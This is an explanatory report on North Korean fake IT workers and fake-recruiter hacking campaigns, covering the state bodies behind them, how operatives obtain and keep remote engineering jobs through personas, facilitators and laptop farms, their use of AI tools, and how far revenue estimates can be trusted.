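# North Korean remote IT workers and fake recruiters at technology and AI companies

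## What are the two North Korean schemes, and who runs them?

North Korea exploits the job market for software engineers in two ways. In the worker scheme, a North Korean programmer takes a remote job under a false identity and passes most of the pay to the state. In the fake-recruiter campaigns, North Korean hackers pose as employers and use a job interview or a coding test to get malware onto an engineer's computer.

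IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a July notice from eleven governments on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives the official description of the worker scheme. North Korean programmers, whom the notice calls IT workers, apply for jobs under a persona, which is a stolen, borrowed or invented identity. They usually need a facilitator, someone outside North Korea who lends the identity, does the interview, moves the money or looks after the employer's laptop. A laptop farm is a home or office where a facilitator keeps these laptops online so that IT workers can control them from abroad.

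One kind of fake-recruiter campaign, Operation Dream Job, is mostly for espionage and sends attractive job offers to engineers the hackers have chosen in advance. The other, Contagious Interview, targets developers in large numbers, mostly to steal their cryptocurrency and passwords.

Some North Korean IT workers pose as both employers and applicants. In the Fortune investigation *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*, Gerut (2025) interviewed a former IT worker who goes by the name Kim Ji-min. He posed as an employer, advertising online for help with a software project, then stole the identities of the developers who answered and applied for jobs as them.

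### Labour abroad, Resolution 2397 and remote work

North Korea sent labourers overseas to earn foreign currency, typically in trades such as construction and fishing, long before it sent programmers. The IT scheme dates from about 2014, though *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the most detailed public account of it, places one software company, Ryugyong Technology, in China as early as 2012. The report comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that began tracking sanctions breaches after a UN panel of experts lost its mandate in 2024.

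The UN Security Council first imposed broad sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and in 2017 it targeted the wages of North Koreans working abroad. Resolution 2375 barred states from issuing them work permits without the approval of the Council's sanctions committee. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, gave member states until December 2019 to send home, with few exceptions, all North Koreans earning income on their territory and the officials who supervised them.

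A rule like that affects workers who have to be on site, such as builders, more than programmers, who can sit in Pyongyang and claim to be in Texas. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, directly links North Korea's growing reliance on disguised IT workers to the sanctions that reduced its older sources of foreign currency. Then the 2020 pandemic got companies used to hiring people they had never met. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, told Gerut that this was when the scheme took off.

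The MSMT thinks the number of countries hosting IT teams has probably fallen. It credits Resolution 2397's deadline for sending workers home, the return of many workers during and after the pandemic, and North Korea's growing capacity to run the work from inside the country. But enforcement is uneven. China repatriated groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers during 2024 but still hosted more IT workers than any other UN member. In Russia that year, an educational organisation sponsored student visas for hundreds of North Koreans, including IT workers, who then took jobs. Countries are still required to send the workers home, and the eleven governments repeated this in July 2026. They also warned that a company that pays a North Korean IT worker may be breaking its own country's law.

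### The state bodies

Many parts of the North Korean state run their own versions of the worker scheme, each through its own front companies and for its own budget. The MSMT found IT teams under the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry, the secret police and Office 39, which manages money for the leadership.

The 313 General Bureau has more IT worker companies than any other North Korean body, according to the MSMT. It belongs to the Munitions Industry Department, the party body that oversees the missile programme. The bureau dates from early 2015, when North Korea reorganised its old state software house, the Korea Computer Center. South Korea has sanctioned 15 North Koreans who it says work for the bureau (CyberScoop, *South Korea sanctions 15 North Koreans for IT worker scams*).

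These organisations can be involved in both IT work and weapons. Ryugyong Technology, which also answers to the Munitions Industry Department, had IT workers in jobs at more than eight foreign companies in 2025 under at least two false personas. The MSMT reports that North Koreans at the same firm had diagrams for missile guidance circuitry and tried to buy drone parts.

The other important body is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, or RGB, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. The security company Kudelski Security says the RGB was formed in 2009 by merging older intelligence agencies, and that it reports directly to Kim Jong Un, bypassing the normal military chain of command. The RGB has the country's best hackers. The MSMT counts at least seven distinct groups in the RGB's Third Bureau. One part of that bureau, the 110 Research Institute, includes the hackers whom the MSMT blames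 for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and several of the largest cryptocurrency thefts on record. Fake job offers are one of their standard methods of gaining access to targets.

The evidence does not support a clean split in which the Munitions Industry Department runs the fake applicants and the RGB runs the fake recruiters. The RGB's 722 Liaison Office does both freelance IT work and hacking. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 security agencies from the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia placed the hackers behind Contagious Interview under the 313 General Bureau. If the agencies are right, the 313 General Bureau employs the most fake applicants and also runs the largest fake recruiter operation.

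### Training, quotas and coercion

Hackers get more formal education than IT workers, who seem to learn more on the job. When the US Treasury sanctioned one North Korean university, it said that many of its hacking students go on to the RGB's cyber units, according to the security news site The Record. The MSMT names a second feeder, Moranbong University, whose recruits often have elite family connections. In one IT team in Laos, run by a front company of the defence ministry, experienced workers taught newcomers technical skills and English before rotating out.

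Each team has a manager, who makes sure that the workers have identity documents and payment accounts and is responsible for their meeting a monthly quota. The MSMT puts that quota at $10,000 or more per worker, but one manager in Russia set his workers targets from $3,500 to $100,000 a month. One group of 15 lived in the dormitory of a clothing factory near the Chinese border city of Dandong and built gambling websites in teams of four.

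A researcher who uses the name SttyK told Gerut that North Korean files left unprotected on the code-hosting site GitHub include a boss's reminder that teams must work at least 14 hours a day. The teams work six days a week and play volleyball on the seventh, recording the results in a spreadsheet.

The MSMT estimates that an IT worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of gross income, and that some have to use their own money to cover what they owe their superiors. An earlier UN panel found that the top earners kept 30 percent and the lowest earners kept 10 percent. Ministry of State Security officers monitor some of the teams abroad to enforce ideology and deter defection.

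Bada Nam, who heads the South Korean refugee organisation PSCORE, told Gerut that workers who miss their quota face humiliation and beatings. The worst outcome is forced return to North Korea, where prison or a labour camp may await both the worker and his family. Some have killed themselves. Nam calls their situation "comparable to modern slavery" and regards the workers as victims as well as perpetrators. Such testimony comes from the few who got out and the people who help them, so we cannot tell from it how common the beatings are. The evidence for the quotas, the minders and the confiscated pay is stronger, because governments have documented them separately.

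An IT worker in this position can still harm an employer. A man whose family will suffer if he misses his target has strong reasons to take a second job, or to steal from his employer when he leaves.

### The names, and who uses them

Each security company sees only part of the activity, sorts what it sees into groups, and gives them its own names. CrowdStrike calls North Korean groups "Chollima", after a winged horse of Korean legend, and Microsoft calls them "Sleet". Other names were first used for a campaign and later for the people behind it.

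| Name | Who uses it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | The press, governments and many vendors | Loosely, almost any North Korean state hackers; for the MSMT, only four groups in the RGB's 110 Research Institute |
| Famous Chollima | CrowdStrike, Cisco Talos | Both IT workers and the hackers behind Contagious Interview |
| Jasper Sleet | Microsoft | IT workers |
| Wagemole | Palo Alto Networks | IT workers, as a campaign |
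| Contagious Interview | Palo Alto Networks, now most of the industry | Mass fake interviews aimed at developers |
| WaterPlum | NTT Security; the US, Japanese, German and Australian agencies | The hackers behind Contagious Interview |
| Operation Dream Job | ClearSky, ESET and others | Selective fake job offers, which vendors usually attribute to Lazarus |

Palo Alto Networks coined the terms Contagious Interview and Wagemole in November 2023 to distinguish fake employers (Contagious Interview) from fake applicants (Wagemole). Eventus Security's *WaterPlum APT Targets Crypto Job Seekers Through ClickFake Interviews with OtterCandy Malware*, a typical vendor notice, loses this distinction by listing both as aliases of Famous Chollima. Even the MSMT is inconsistent, describing Wagemole in one chapter as North Koreans applying for jobs and in another as North Koreans posting fake job adverts.

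"Lazarus" is the least informative of these names. The French company Sekoia used it in the title of its study of a Contagious Interview offshoot. The MSMT drew on that study but excluded Contagious Interview from its own definition of Lazarus. When a writer blames Lazarus in a headline, readers can therefore conclude little more than that the writer suspects North Korea.

### How attribution works, and who disputes it

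Investigators attribute these schemes in stages, and outsiders can check less at each one. They first group incidents that share malware, servers, working habits and targets. Then they look for a tie to North Korea, such as payments that end with known North Koreans or logins from the country's few internet addresses. Last, they assign the group to a particular bureau, a step for which the public mostly has to rely on what governments say.

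One example is a fake cryptocurrency game called DeTankWar. Microsoft caught a group it calls Moonstone Sleet promoting the game in early 2024 through a sham company. One of the MSMT governments separately identified a developer of the game as Sin Chong Min, a manager of IT workers in North Korea with past ties to Chinyong, a company under the defence ministry. The two findings are consistent, but the MSMT still listed Moonstone Sleet under "unconfirmed affiliation" because it had no further sign of a current link between the hackers and Chinyong.

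In October 2025, Contagious Interview was listed under the same heading. By September 2026, the four governments had attributed it to the 313 General Bureau, and Starks reports that they cited internet addresses the hackers shared with IT workers. Shared addresses are decent evidence that people work side by side, but weaker evidence that they have the same boss, because separate teams can rent the same relay servers.

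Much of what the MSMT asserts about bureaus and front companies is sourced only to "MSMT Participating State information" in a footnote. The governments say they checked the material against multiple sources and have high confidence in it, but readers cannot repeat the check. The German Federal Foreign Office's July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* does not provide independent confirmation, because its signatories are the same eleven states that make up the MSMT. Better independent evidence comes from material that North Koreans carelessly exposed, such as the GitHub files and a badly configured server on which outside analysts found North Koreans doing animation work for foreign studios.

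Those analysts write for 38 North, a publication that specialises in North Korea, which has also published the most useful criticism of the MSMT's account. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) accepts that the scheme exists, but objects that the MSMT treats IT workers as a branch of the hacking programme and so may confuse people who earn wages with people who break into systems. For example, in 2024 probable IT workers stole $62.5 million from the cryptocurrency game Munchables, could not launder it, and gave it back. Trained hackers would hardly have had that difficulty. The MSMT can reply that IT workers took part in several other thefts too, so the two groups clearly overlap. It is not known whether anyone plans that overlap or whether it arises case by case, which matters to an employer who discovers an IT worker on the payroll.

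North Korea rejects all of these accusations and, as The Record notes, has consistently denied cyber-espionage and cryptocurrency theft. Its foreign ministry responded to the July 2026 alert within days. The ministry called the warning groundless slander, 조 (2026) reported in *한미일 등 ‘北 IT인력 공동대응’에…北 “무근거한 중상모략* for the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. *朝鲜批美国炒作“网络威胁论”是毫无根据的污蔑阴谋* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), gives a longer version of the statement in Chinese. In it, the ministry's spokesperson dismisses the MSMT as an illegal body that spreads disinformation, and blames the United States for militarising cyberspace through the first cyber command and joint exercises.

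The MSMT does consist of the United States and its partners, which is a fair reason to want evidence from elsewhere. But the statement, as Sputnik reported it, doesn't address any individual case, including those of facilitators who pleaded guilty in American courts, such as Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona. Those pleas are strong evidence that the worker scheme is real, but much weaker evidence of which bureau in Pyongyang collected the money.

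## How does an operative get a remote engineering job and keep it?

Placing an IT worker in a company usually takes several people, and the employer meets only one or two of them. One person builds the persona and sends the applications, another may speak in the interview, a facilitator in the country where the worker claims to live receives the laptop, and somebody writes the code. An IT worker can do most of this himself, but according to the FBI's 13 October notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), dozens of teams now pay outsiders, including Americans, for a growing list of tasks, partly because companies have become better at spotting North Korean workers.

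### Building the persona

An invented person and a bought account may be enough for small freelance jobs. Full-time work for an American company is harder because the employer runs a background check, files tax forms and pays into a bank account, so the team usually wants a real person's details. Security researchers at Flare and IBM X-Force examined IT workers' spreadsheets, messages and browser histories for *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), and found that the workers often needed Western collaborators to pass the screening for full-time jobs.

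Operatives can buy identities cheaply. Nisos, a company that investigates risks from employees and applicants, studied one cell of 22 operatives in *People, Process, Personas*. The cell paid brokers between $20 and $200 for each item, such as a set of personal details or an account. The operatives checked their purchases, for example by looking up whether a Social Security number was valid, and then usually opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in the victim's name. They also used their personas as references for one another, so an employer who contacted a referee could be talking to another member of the cell.

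A new account can give an operative away, because an engineer with eight years' experience rarely has a month-old LinkedIn profile. The FBI says IT workers now avoid this problem by paying to use facilitators' own social media and professional accounts. These accounts often have years of genuine activity.

Researchers at the security company Group-IB found two persona packages in an archive left in a code repository. The larger one, for a supposed Serbian developer called Dejan Teofilovic, listed accounts for email, freelance sites, payment services and remote-desktop software, and included a library of replies to job adverts, some dating from 2021. The names are easy to swap. Someone used a linked GitHub account to seek work as Nicolas Sammaritano of Buenos Aires in October 2023 and as Caddo Smith of Texas in May 2024, with much the same technical profile.

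### Applying in bulk

The cell that Nisos studied sent at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received at least 76 job offers. It also had more than 21,645 interviews, according to the technology news site TechRadar. That is about one interview for every eight applications and one offer for every 285 interviews. On average, each operative sent about 7,600 applications and went through nearly 1,000 interviews to get three or four offers. The interview count is so high that it probably includes short screening calls and repeat rounds with the same company.

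Flare and IBM X-Force found individuals applying for 30 to more than 120 jobs a day, and some had assistants. The FBI says many teams now pay freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, to apply by hand for as many openings as they can in a set time.

The recruiter receives many well-matched résumés. In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks says that within 12 hours of a large client posting a job, more than 90 percent of the applicants were suspected North Koreans. This is one case, reported by a company that sells protection against the problem, and nobody can be sure who an applicant is after 12 hours.

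Nisos itself received an application of this kind in June 2025, from a supposed AI architect in Florida. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the résumé repeated the job advert almost word for word and listed tools that did not yet exist when the applicant claimed to have used them.

### Who turns up to the interview

Sometimes the IT worker does the interview himself, with help. The Florida applicant kept looking at another screen, so Nisos asked him how a made-up storm, Hurricane George, had affected his area. He began with "How can I say?", as he did whenever he needed an unscripted answer, and then calmly reported some minor rain and wind. Nisos concluded that he was waiting for answers from a chatbot.

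Sometimes the person who appears on video is the person named on the résumé. An American called Raney told Fortune (2025) that his recruiters wanted to use his real identity to pass background checks. They would do nearly all the work, but he had to appear at the video meetings. They also turned his headshot black and white so it would look different from other pictures of him online.

A third option is to hire a stand-in abroad. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) describes an operative, code-named Sea, who managed the LinkedIn profile of "Jack Long", an invented American programmer. Sea rewrote Long's résumé to fit the skills of Hasan, a developer in Iran, and applied for over 100 jobs a day in Long's name. When a company called back, Hasan did the interview. If a stand-in failed an interview, an operative watched the recording and coached him for the next one.

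Flare identified at least 14 named Iranians at various stages of recruitment, and at least two Iranians received formal offers from American employers. The operatives also looked at Syrian and Lebanese candidates, and one operative searched online for whether Iranians or Lebanese speak better English. Flare also lists Saudi Arabia, but the reports it quotes contain only the abbreviation "SA", which could equally mean South Africa.

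Developers in sanctioned countries have the skills for these jobs but few legal ways to get them. One recruiter asked candidates whether they were "comfortable working under someone else's identity". An offer letter listed pay of $500 a month for a part-time "Interview Associate", rising to $2,700 after a placement. Someone who could not do the technical work could still earn $1,500 a month by attending company meetings.

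These recruits knew they were taking part in a deception, but many may not have known who was behind it. One operative, working from a machine on a North Korean internal network, told recruits he had emigrated to the United States in 2016. In other job screenings that Flare and IBM X-Force reviewed, candidates seemed confused when the recruiter suggested a more American name.

### Passing the identity checks

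A background check shows whether the named person exists and has a clean record, so an IT worker using a real American's identity is judged on that American's record. Drug tests and fingerprinting are harder to fake because someone has to attend in person, but the FBI says facilitators now do both for the worker. Nisos found that the cell it investigated altered the photographs on driving licences to match whoever was attending the interview or drug test.

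The checks stop some placements, but not all. One operative in Flare's documents expected to lose a job at a major American telecommunications company because of a fingerprint test. Another passed the background check at a business software company, received the laptop and started work at $125,000 a year.

Some forged identity documents are poor. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* describes how Eldritch and García posed as founders of a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three suspected North Korean IT workers. One said he lived in Pasadena, Texas, but sent a California driving licence, and the image file contained traces of Google's Gemini AI. Another sent what looked like a genuine photograph of a licence, but it had someone else's name on it.

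In a large company, one team may do the interview, another the paperwork and a third the shipping, and an outside agency may handle any of these. Okta, which sells login and identity software, argues that this gives facilitators an opening at every stage, because nobody checks that the same person has appeared throughout. Even meeting in person may not confirm who the worker is. The July 2026 alert from eleven governments warns that IT workers have used proxies to meet clients face to face.

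### How a laptop farm works

After hiring the operative, the company ships a laptop to an American address, perhaps after a late request to change the address. A facilitator keeps the laptop running at home, so it connects from an ordinary home internet connection, as the company would expect.

The simplest way for an IT worker to control the company's laptop from abroad is with remote-desktop software such as AnyDesk or Chrome Remote Desktop. The program runs on the laptop, sends him a live picture of the screen, and carries out his mouse movements and keystrokes. Technical support staff use the same programs legitimately. But the company can see what is installed on its laptop, so it can find or block the program.

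A KVM-over-IP device (KVM stands for keyboard, video and mouse) lets the IT worker control the laptop over the internet without installing software on it, so security programs have much less to detect. The facilitator connects a small box to the laptop, which treats the box as an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse. The box sends the screen picture to the IT worker and passes the worker's typing back. The worker can control the laptop even before it has finished starting up. The FBI says some IT workers use a second laptop in the same house to control the first.

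An IT worker in China might connect to the laptop farm through a VPN, which hides his location, and control the laptop there. The laptop logs in to the company from the facilitator's home, and the company's network records only that login.

Nisos pretended to hire the Florida applicant and sent him a rigged laptop. Its camera showed the inside of a farm, a closet stacked with machines. Mascellino reports that the network had roughly 40 devices, about 20 of them in active use, and that the cell held jobs at several companies at once under different personas. Nisos believes hundreds of such farms operate across the United States.

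By October 2026 the FBI was seeing laptops spread across more, smaller farms to limit the damage from losing one. When police shut a large farm, such as the one Christina Chapman ran in Arizona, many IT workers can lose their jobs at once. Small farms are probably also harder to find, because a house that receives two laptops attracts less attention than one that receives fifty.

Most IT workers also have to record their screens so that their bosses can check their daily work. The recordings are stored on the worker's own device, outside the control of the company that hired them. According to the FBI, even an IT worker who only wants the salary will therefore nearly always take company data.

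### Doing the work

Nisos found three arrangements in the cell it studied. In one, an American facilitator appeared as the employee while the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. In another, the operative filled both roles. In the third, the operative appeared as the employee and paid an outsider, whom the cell called a "bidder", to do the work.

The FBI says North Koreans increasingly win jobs at Western companies and subcontract the work to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary. A company that investigates a suspicious employee may then find a Pakistani programmer doing the work and no sign of North Korea. The company has also lost control of its code to a freelancer whom even the IT worker may barely know.

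Flare and IBM X-Force reconstructed the routine of IT workers who do the job themselves. A worker opens a task, puts it through Google Translate, asks ChatGPT how to solve it, translates the answer, looks up anything still unclear, and submits acceptable code. Before the team's daily meeting, he writes his update in somewhat stiff English and translates it back into Korean to check that it makes sense.

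After some weeks or months, the manager often starts to ask questions. The worker may struggle with tools he claimed to know, or need someone to walk him through a fix. Some workers pasted messages from human resources about their performance into Google Translate. When a company fires him, the facilitator posts the laptop back, and the worker asks about his last pay cheque. By then he has usually applied for other jobs or already has another.

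### Moving the pay

Wages often go into an American bank account, so the employer may notice nothing odd about the payments. Someone may have opened the account with the stolen identity, or it may belong to a third party who sends the money to an account abroad and keeps a fee. According to the eleven governments, IT workers often try to avoid direct deposit and ask for cryptocurrency or a money-transfer service instead. The workers change their payment details unusually often because banks and platforms keep closing their accounts.

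If an American facilitator took half of a $125,000 salary, the North Korean side would get about $62,500 before tax. The FBI estimates that the state takes 85 to 90 percent of the worker's earnings, so the worker might keep $6,000 to $9,000.

Facilitators are breaking the law, and the FBI says IT workers have threatened Americans with violence to make them keep helping. The teams look for people in financial trouble, who are more likely to comply without asking questions.

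### Jasmine's first three weeks

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of a single cell, written by a researcher who talked their way into its internal chat. It follows a recruit who used the name Jasmine. She introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev" but soon corrected herself, because she could not program. The cell had recruited her as a caller, someone with good spoken English who attends interviews and client meetings while developers do the technical work.

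Jasmine had never had a job interview. Within days, the cell gave her a persona, with two to three weeks to build its online accounts, and had her meet a client's chief executive. Colleagues used ChatGPT to write her biography, including a timed five-minute introduction for interviews. They generated the work history with a standard prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies", which makes the history harder for an American employer to check.

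A shared workbook held about 1,200 female identities for eight countries. Another sheet contained the bank details, identification numbers and credit scores of three real American women. Jasmine was one of three women in the cell, and her tasks included developing hundreds of these personas. A male IT worker would struggle to use them on a video call, so hiring women as callers may simply give the cell more identities to use.

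The client came through MageHire, a US staffing agency that offers start-ups engineers for AI automation and server-side software. McKenzie alleges, with high confidence, that MageHire is a front for the cell and that its chief executive, an American citizen, knowingly places the operatives under false identities. The cell shared a chat workspace with the chief executive, with more than 190,000 messages since July 2022. However, the team's leader said the chief executive was sent a member list, and that list described the operatives as Chinese, Japanese and Russian. He may therefore have known the names were false without knowing that the operatives were North Korean.

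The cells that Nisos and Flare investigated divided the work much as the one McKenzie investigated did, although the people in each role differed. In McKenzie's case the callers were members of the cell, in Flare's they were often Iranians, and in Nisos's they included both the cell's own operatives and Americans. All three investigators found managers who tracked output and AI tools used to write the personas' histories.

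The cells differed most in how they found work. The cell Nisos studied needed thousands of applications for each offer. Jasmine's had an agency with existing clients, so a complete beginner could meet a chief executive in her first days. Michael Barnhart told Fortune (2025) that some IT workers set up front companies posing as recruiters or web-design agencies, which large companies then hired. Flare and IBM X-Force found that IT workers also join genuine web agencies and get accounts on their customers' systems. A client that hires an agency may never have vetted the person working on its software.

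### What AI adds

Much of the work in a placement is writing, translating and keeping track of lies, which language models do well. Okta tracked facilitators as they signed in to AI services that draft and test résumés, run mock interviews, and transcribe and translate conversations across many phone and chat accounts. They also used recruiting software, and Okta thinks they posted job adverts copied from real companies to collect genuine applicants' résumés and learn from them. Okta could see the sign-ins but not what the facilitators did afterwards, so it inferred these uses from what each service offers.

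AI companies can see the requests operatives send to their models. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes users who invented job applicants and referees to vouch for them, and who seem to have used ChatGPT for answers during interviews. Once hired, they used it to write code and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls or logging in from the wrong country.

By June, some operatives were trying to automate résumé writing. OpenAI's follow-up, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), separates core operators, who built the tools and recruited people to host laptops, from likely contractors, who filled in applications and asked when they would be paid. OpenAI could not establish where any of them were, but linked them to North Korea because they behaved like known North Korean IT workers.

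In August 2025, Anthropic concluded that North Korean operatives whose accounts it had banned could not write code or communicate professionally without its model Claude, yet were holding down engineering jobs (Anthropic, 2025). Front-end development, meaning the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61 percent of their use of Claude, general programming 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent and server-side work 3 percent. About 80 percent of the use was consistent with people who already had jobs and needed help with routine debugging and office small talk. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples, a user asks what a smiley typed in punctuation marks means.

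Some IT workers probably can't do the work without Claude, but that is too strong as a general description. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude but not what they can do without it, and some of the accounts may have belonged to hired callers or subcontractors. The eleven governments say that IT workers often have high-level skills, and Flare describes a range from very competent to inefficient.

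### Can a worker who depends on a model do the job?

Eldritch and García gave their three hires virtual computers that recorded everything, so they could watch them work. The men worked quickly but not well. They looked up the basics of software they were supposed to be experts in, pasted a web address into a box meant for a cryptocurrency wallet, and complained to ChatGPT when they could not get free test money. The front-end developer's pages looked generic and machine-made. The test was unfair in some ways, because the researchers deliberately cut the network and hid the mouse cursor. It also covered only three people, whom nobody had seriously vetted.

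The evidence from real jobs is more mixed. IT workers who use AI can often satisfy an employer for weeks or months, particularly on routine front-end tasks, but then run into trouble when a colleague asks them to explain something. That may still be long enough to make a profit, since three months at $125,000 a year comes to about $31,000 and the identity may have cost a few hundred dollars. Okta also thinks jobs lasting a few weeks or months can be profitable if a team gets enough of them.

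The models have also improved since 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) warns that investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign of a sophisticated attacker. The warning is about hackers, but the same reasoning applies to employees, so a manager can learn less than before about an engineer from the quality of their code. Heavy use of AI is not suspicious in itself either when honest colleagues also rely on it.

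Technical interviews still reject almost all of these applicants. If the Nisos cell got one offer from every 285 interviews, its success rate was far lower than an ordinary engineer would expect. But the cell could fail hundreds of times and keep applying, and each company saw only its own interview. A harder coding test would screen out some of the weaker IT workers, but it would do little to stop a team that sends a skilled Iranian developer to take the test and gives the job to someone else.

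## How large is the worker scheme, and how far can the figures be trusted?

The worker scheme probably earns North Korea a few hundred million dollars a year. American officials put the 2024 total at nearly $800 million, but that would require the average IT worker to earn more than twice what governments themselves report. No government has published the data behind its estimate, so outsiders have to check the totals against court cases and studies by security companies.

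### The official estimates

The $800 million figure comes from a March 2026 U.S. Treasury press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, which does not explain how the figure was calculated. It matches the top of the range in the MSMT's October 2025 report, which cites only unpublished information from a member government. The United States belongs to the MSMT, so the Treasury probably took only the upper end of a shared estimate.

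Gerut's 2025 investigation reports two other estimates, from the former UN panel of experts and the FBI. The MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives the most recent official total, but it covers far more than IT workers. None of the five figures comes with a calculation that outsiders could repeat.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
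|---|---|---|
| UN panel of experts | $250 million to $600 million a year | IT workers, in 2024 or earlier |
| FBI | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion | IT workers, total for the five years to 2025 |
| MSMT, October 2025 | $350 million to $800 million | IT workers, 2024 |
| U.S. Treasury, March 2026 | Nearly $800 million | IT workers, 2024 |
| MSMT, September 2026 | $450 million to $800 million | All North Korean labourers abroad, 2025 |

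The FBI's estimate conflicts with the others. It is at most $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is less than the UN panel's minimum. The FBI may have counted only money it could trace, or only money from American companies.

The September 2026 figure and the Treasury's both reach $800 million, but the September figure covers 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans in at least 17 countries, including people who assemble military drones in Russia. The MSMT estimates that the 15,000 to 30,000 labourers in Russia earn an average of $7,500 a year, or roughly $110 million to $225 million together. The report also covers an IT cell in Russia, so its overall figure probably includes IT workers abroad. If it does, they must have earned far less than $800 million in 2025.

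North Korea dismissed the September report as the work of a U.S.-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The MSMT had given 35 countries advance notice of its findings and included replies that added new information, but it admits it could not verify every media report it used.

News reports have made some of these figures look larger than they are. The Block's *US sanctions DPRK IT facilitators over crypto transactions in $800 million scheme* (2026) attributes the whole $800 million to fraudulent American jobs, but the MSMT's range covers IT workers worldwide. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026) gives about $2.8 billion over two years for a wider North Korean campaign that includes the worker scheme. The MSMT's totals for stolen cryptocurrency, $1.19 billion in 2024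 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, add up to about the same amount, so the $2.8 billion probably includes no wages.

The Treasury also presents the full $800 million as funding for weapons. The MSMT, however, says that the organisations that run the IT teams spend at least part of the earnings on weapons, and that some of the money goes on domestic construction and consumer goods.

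### Two laptop farms

Court cases provide better evidence, because investigators can count employers, bank deposits and seized laptops. Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona was the largest by revenue that the authorities had shut down by October 2025. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), a version of the Justice Department's announcement, she helped IT workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme also defrauded two foreign companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million.

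Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, which she had stored with notes showing the company and identity linked to each. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The IT workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

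Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two unrelated men from New Jersey, took part in a similar scheme from about 2021 to October 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that it involved more than 100 companies, at least 80 stolen identities and over $5 million in revenue. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet contacts, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

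The two men also set up shell companies with no staff to make the IT workers appear affiliated with real American businesses. Someone in the scheme took export-controlled files from a defence contractor. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced prison sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. Eight other defendants are still at large.

Chapman's scheme earned about $55,000 per company and the Wangs' about $50,000. Earnings per identity differed much more, because Chapman's scheme used each identity at an average of four or five companies, earning about $250,000, while the Wangs' used each at one or two, earning about $62,000. Earnings per company are therefore the better unit for testing the national totals, though they are still rough because prosecutors round their figures and one company may have hired several IT workers.

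A worker earning $125,000 a year would make $50,000 to $55,000 in about five months. Nike, one of the companies in Chapman's case, paid its IT worker about $75,000 over five months, according to Gerut. In the Wang case, employers also had legal fees, network repairs and other damage, which the Justice Department puts at a minimum of $3 million, or up to about $30,000 per company.

Some of the revenue went to American facilitators rather than to North Korea. The Wangs and four others received nearly $700,000, about 14 percent of the total, while Chapman's share was about 1 percent.

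### Are there enough workers to earn $800 million?

The MSMT's 2025 report also estimates that there are 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, and fewer than 100 in Laos and four African countries. The total is 1,630 to 3,085, plus an unknown number in Cambodia.

According to the MSMT, IT workers abroad earn an average of $10,000 a month, and those in North Korea may earn about the same. At that rate, all of them together would earn between $196 million and $370 million a year, and the top of that estimate barely reaches the bottom of the MSMT's revenue range.

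The average is weak evidence because the MSMT took it from two news articles. The MSMT's September 2026 report cites the 2025 report for the claim that IT workers in Russia and China may earn "up to" $10,000 a month, but the 2025 report gave that figure as an average. 38 North interprets the 2025 report as putting typical earnings at $3,500 to $10,000. If either of these later versions is closer to the truth, the scheme earns even less.

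The table below shows how many employers each IT worker would need in a year to reach the MSMT's totals if every employer paid $55,000, as in Chapman's case.

| Total revenue in a year | Number of IT workers | Earnings per worker | Employers per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | 3,085 | $113,000 | 2.1 |
| $350 million | 1,630 | $215,000 | 3.9 |
| $800 million | 3,085 | $259,000 | 4.7 |
| $800 million | 1,630 | $491,000 | 8.9 |

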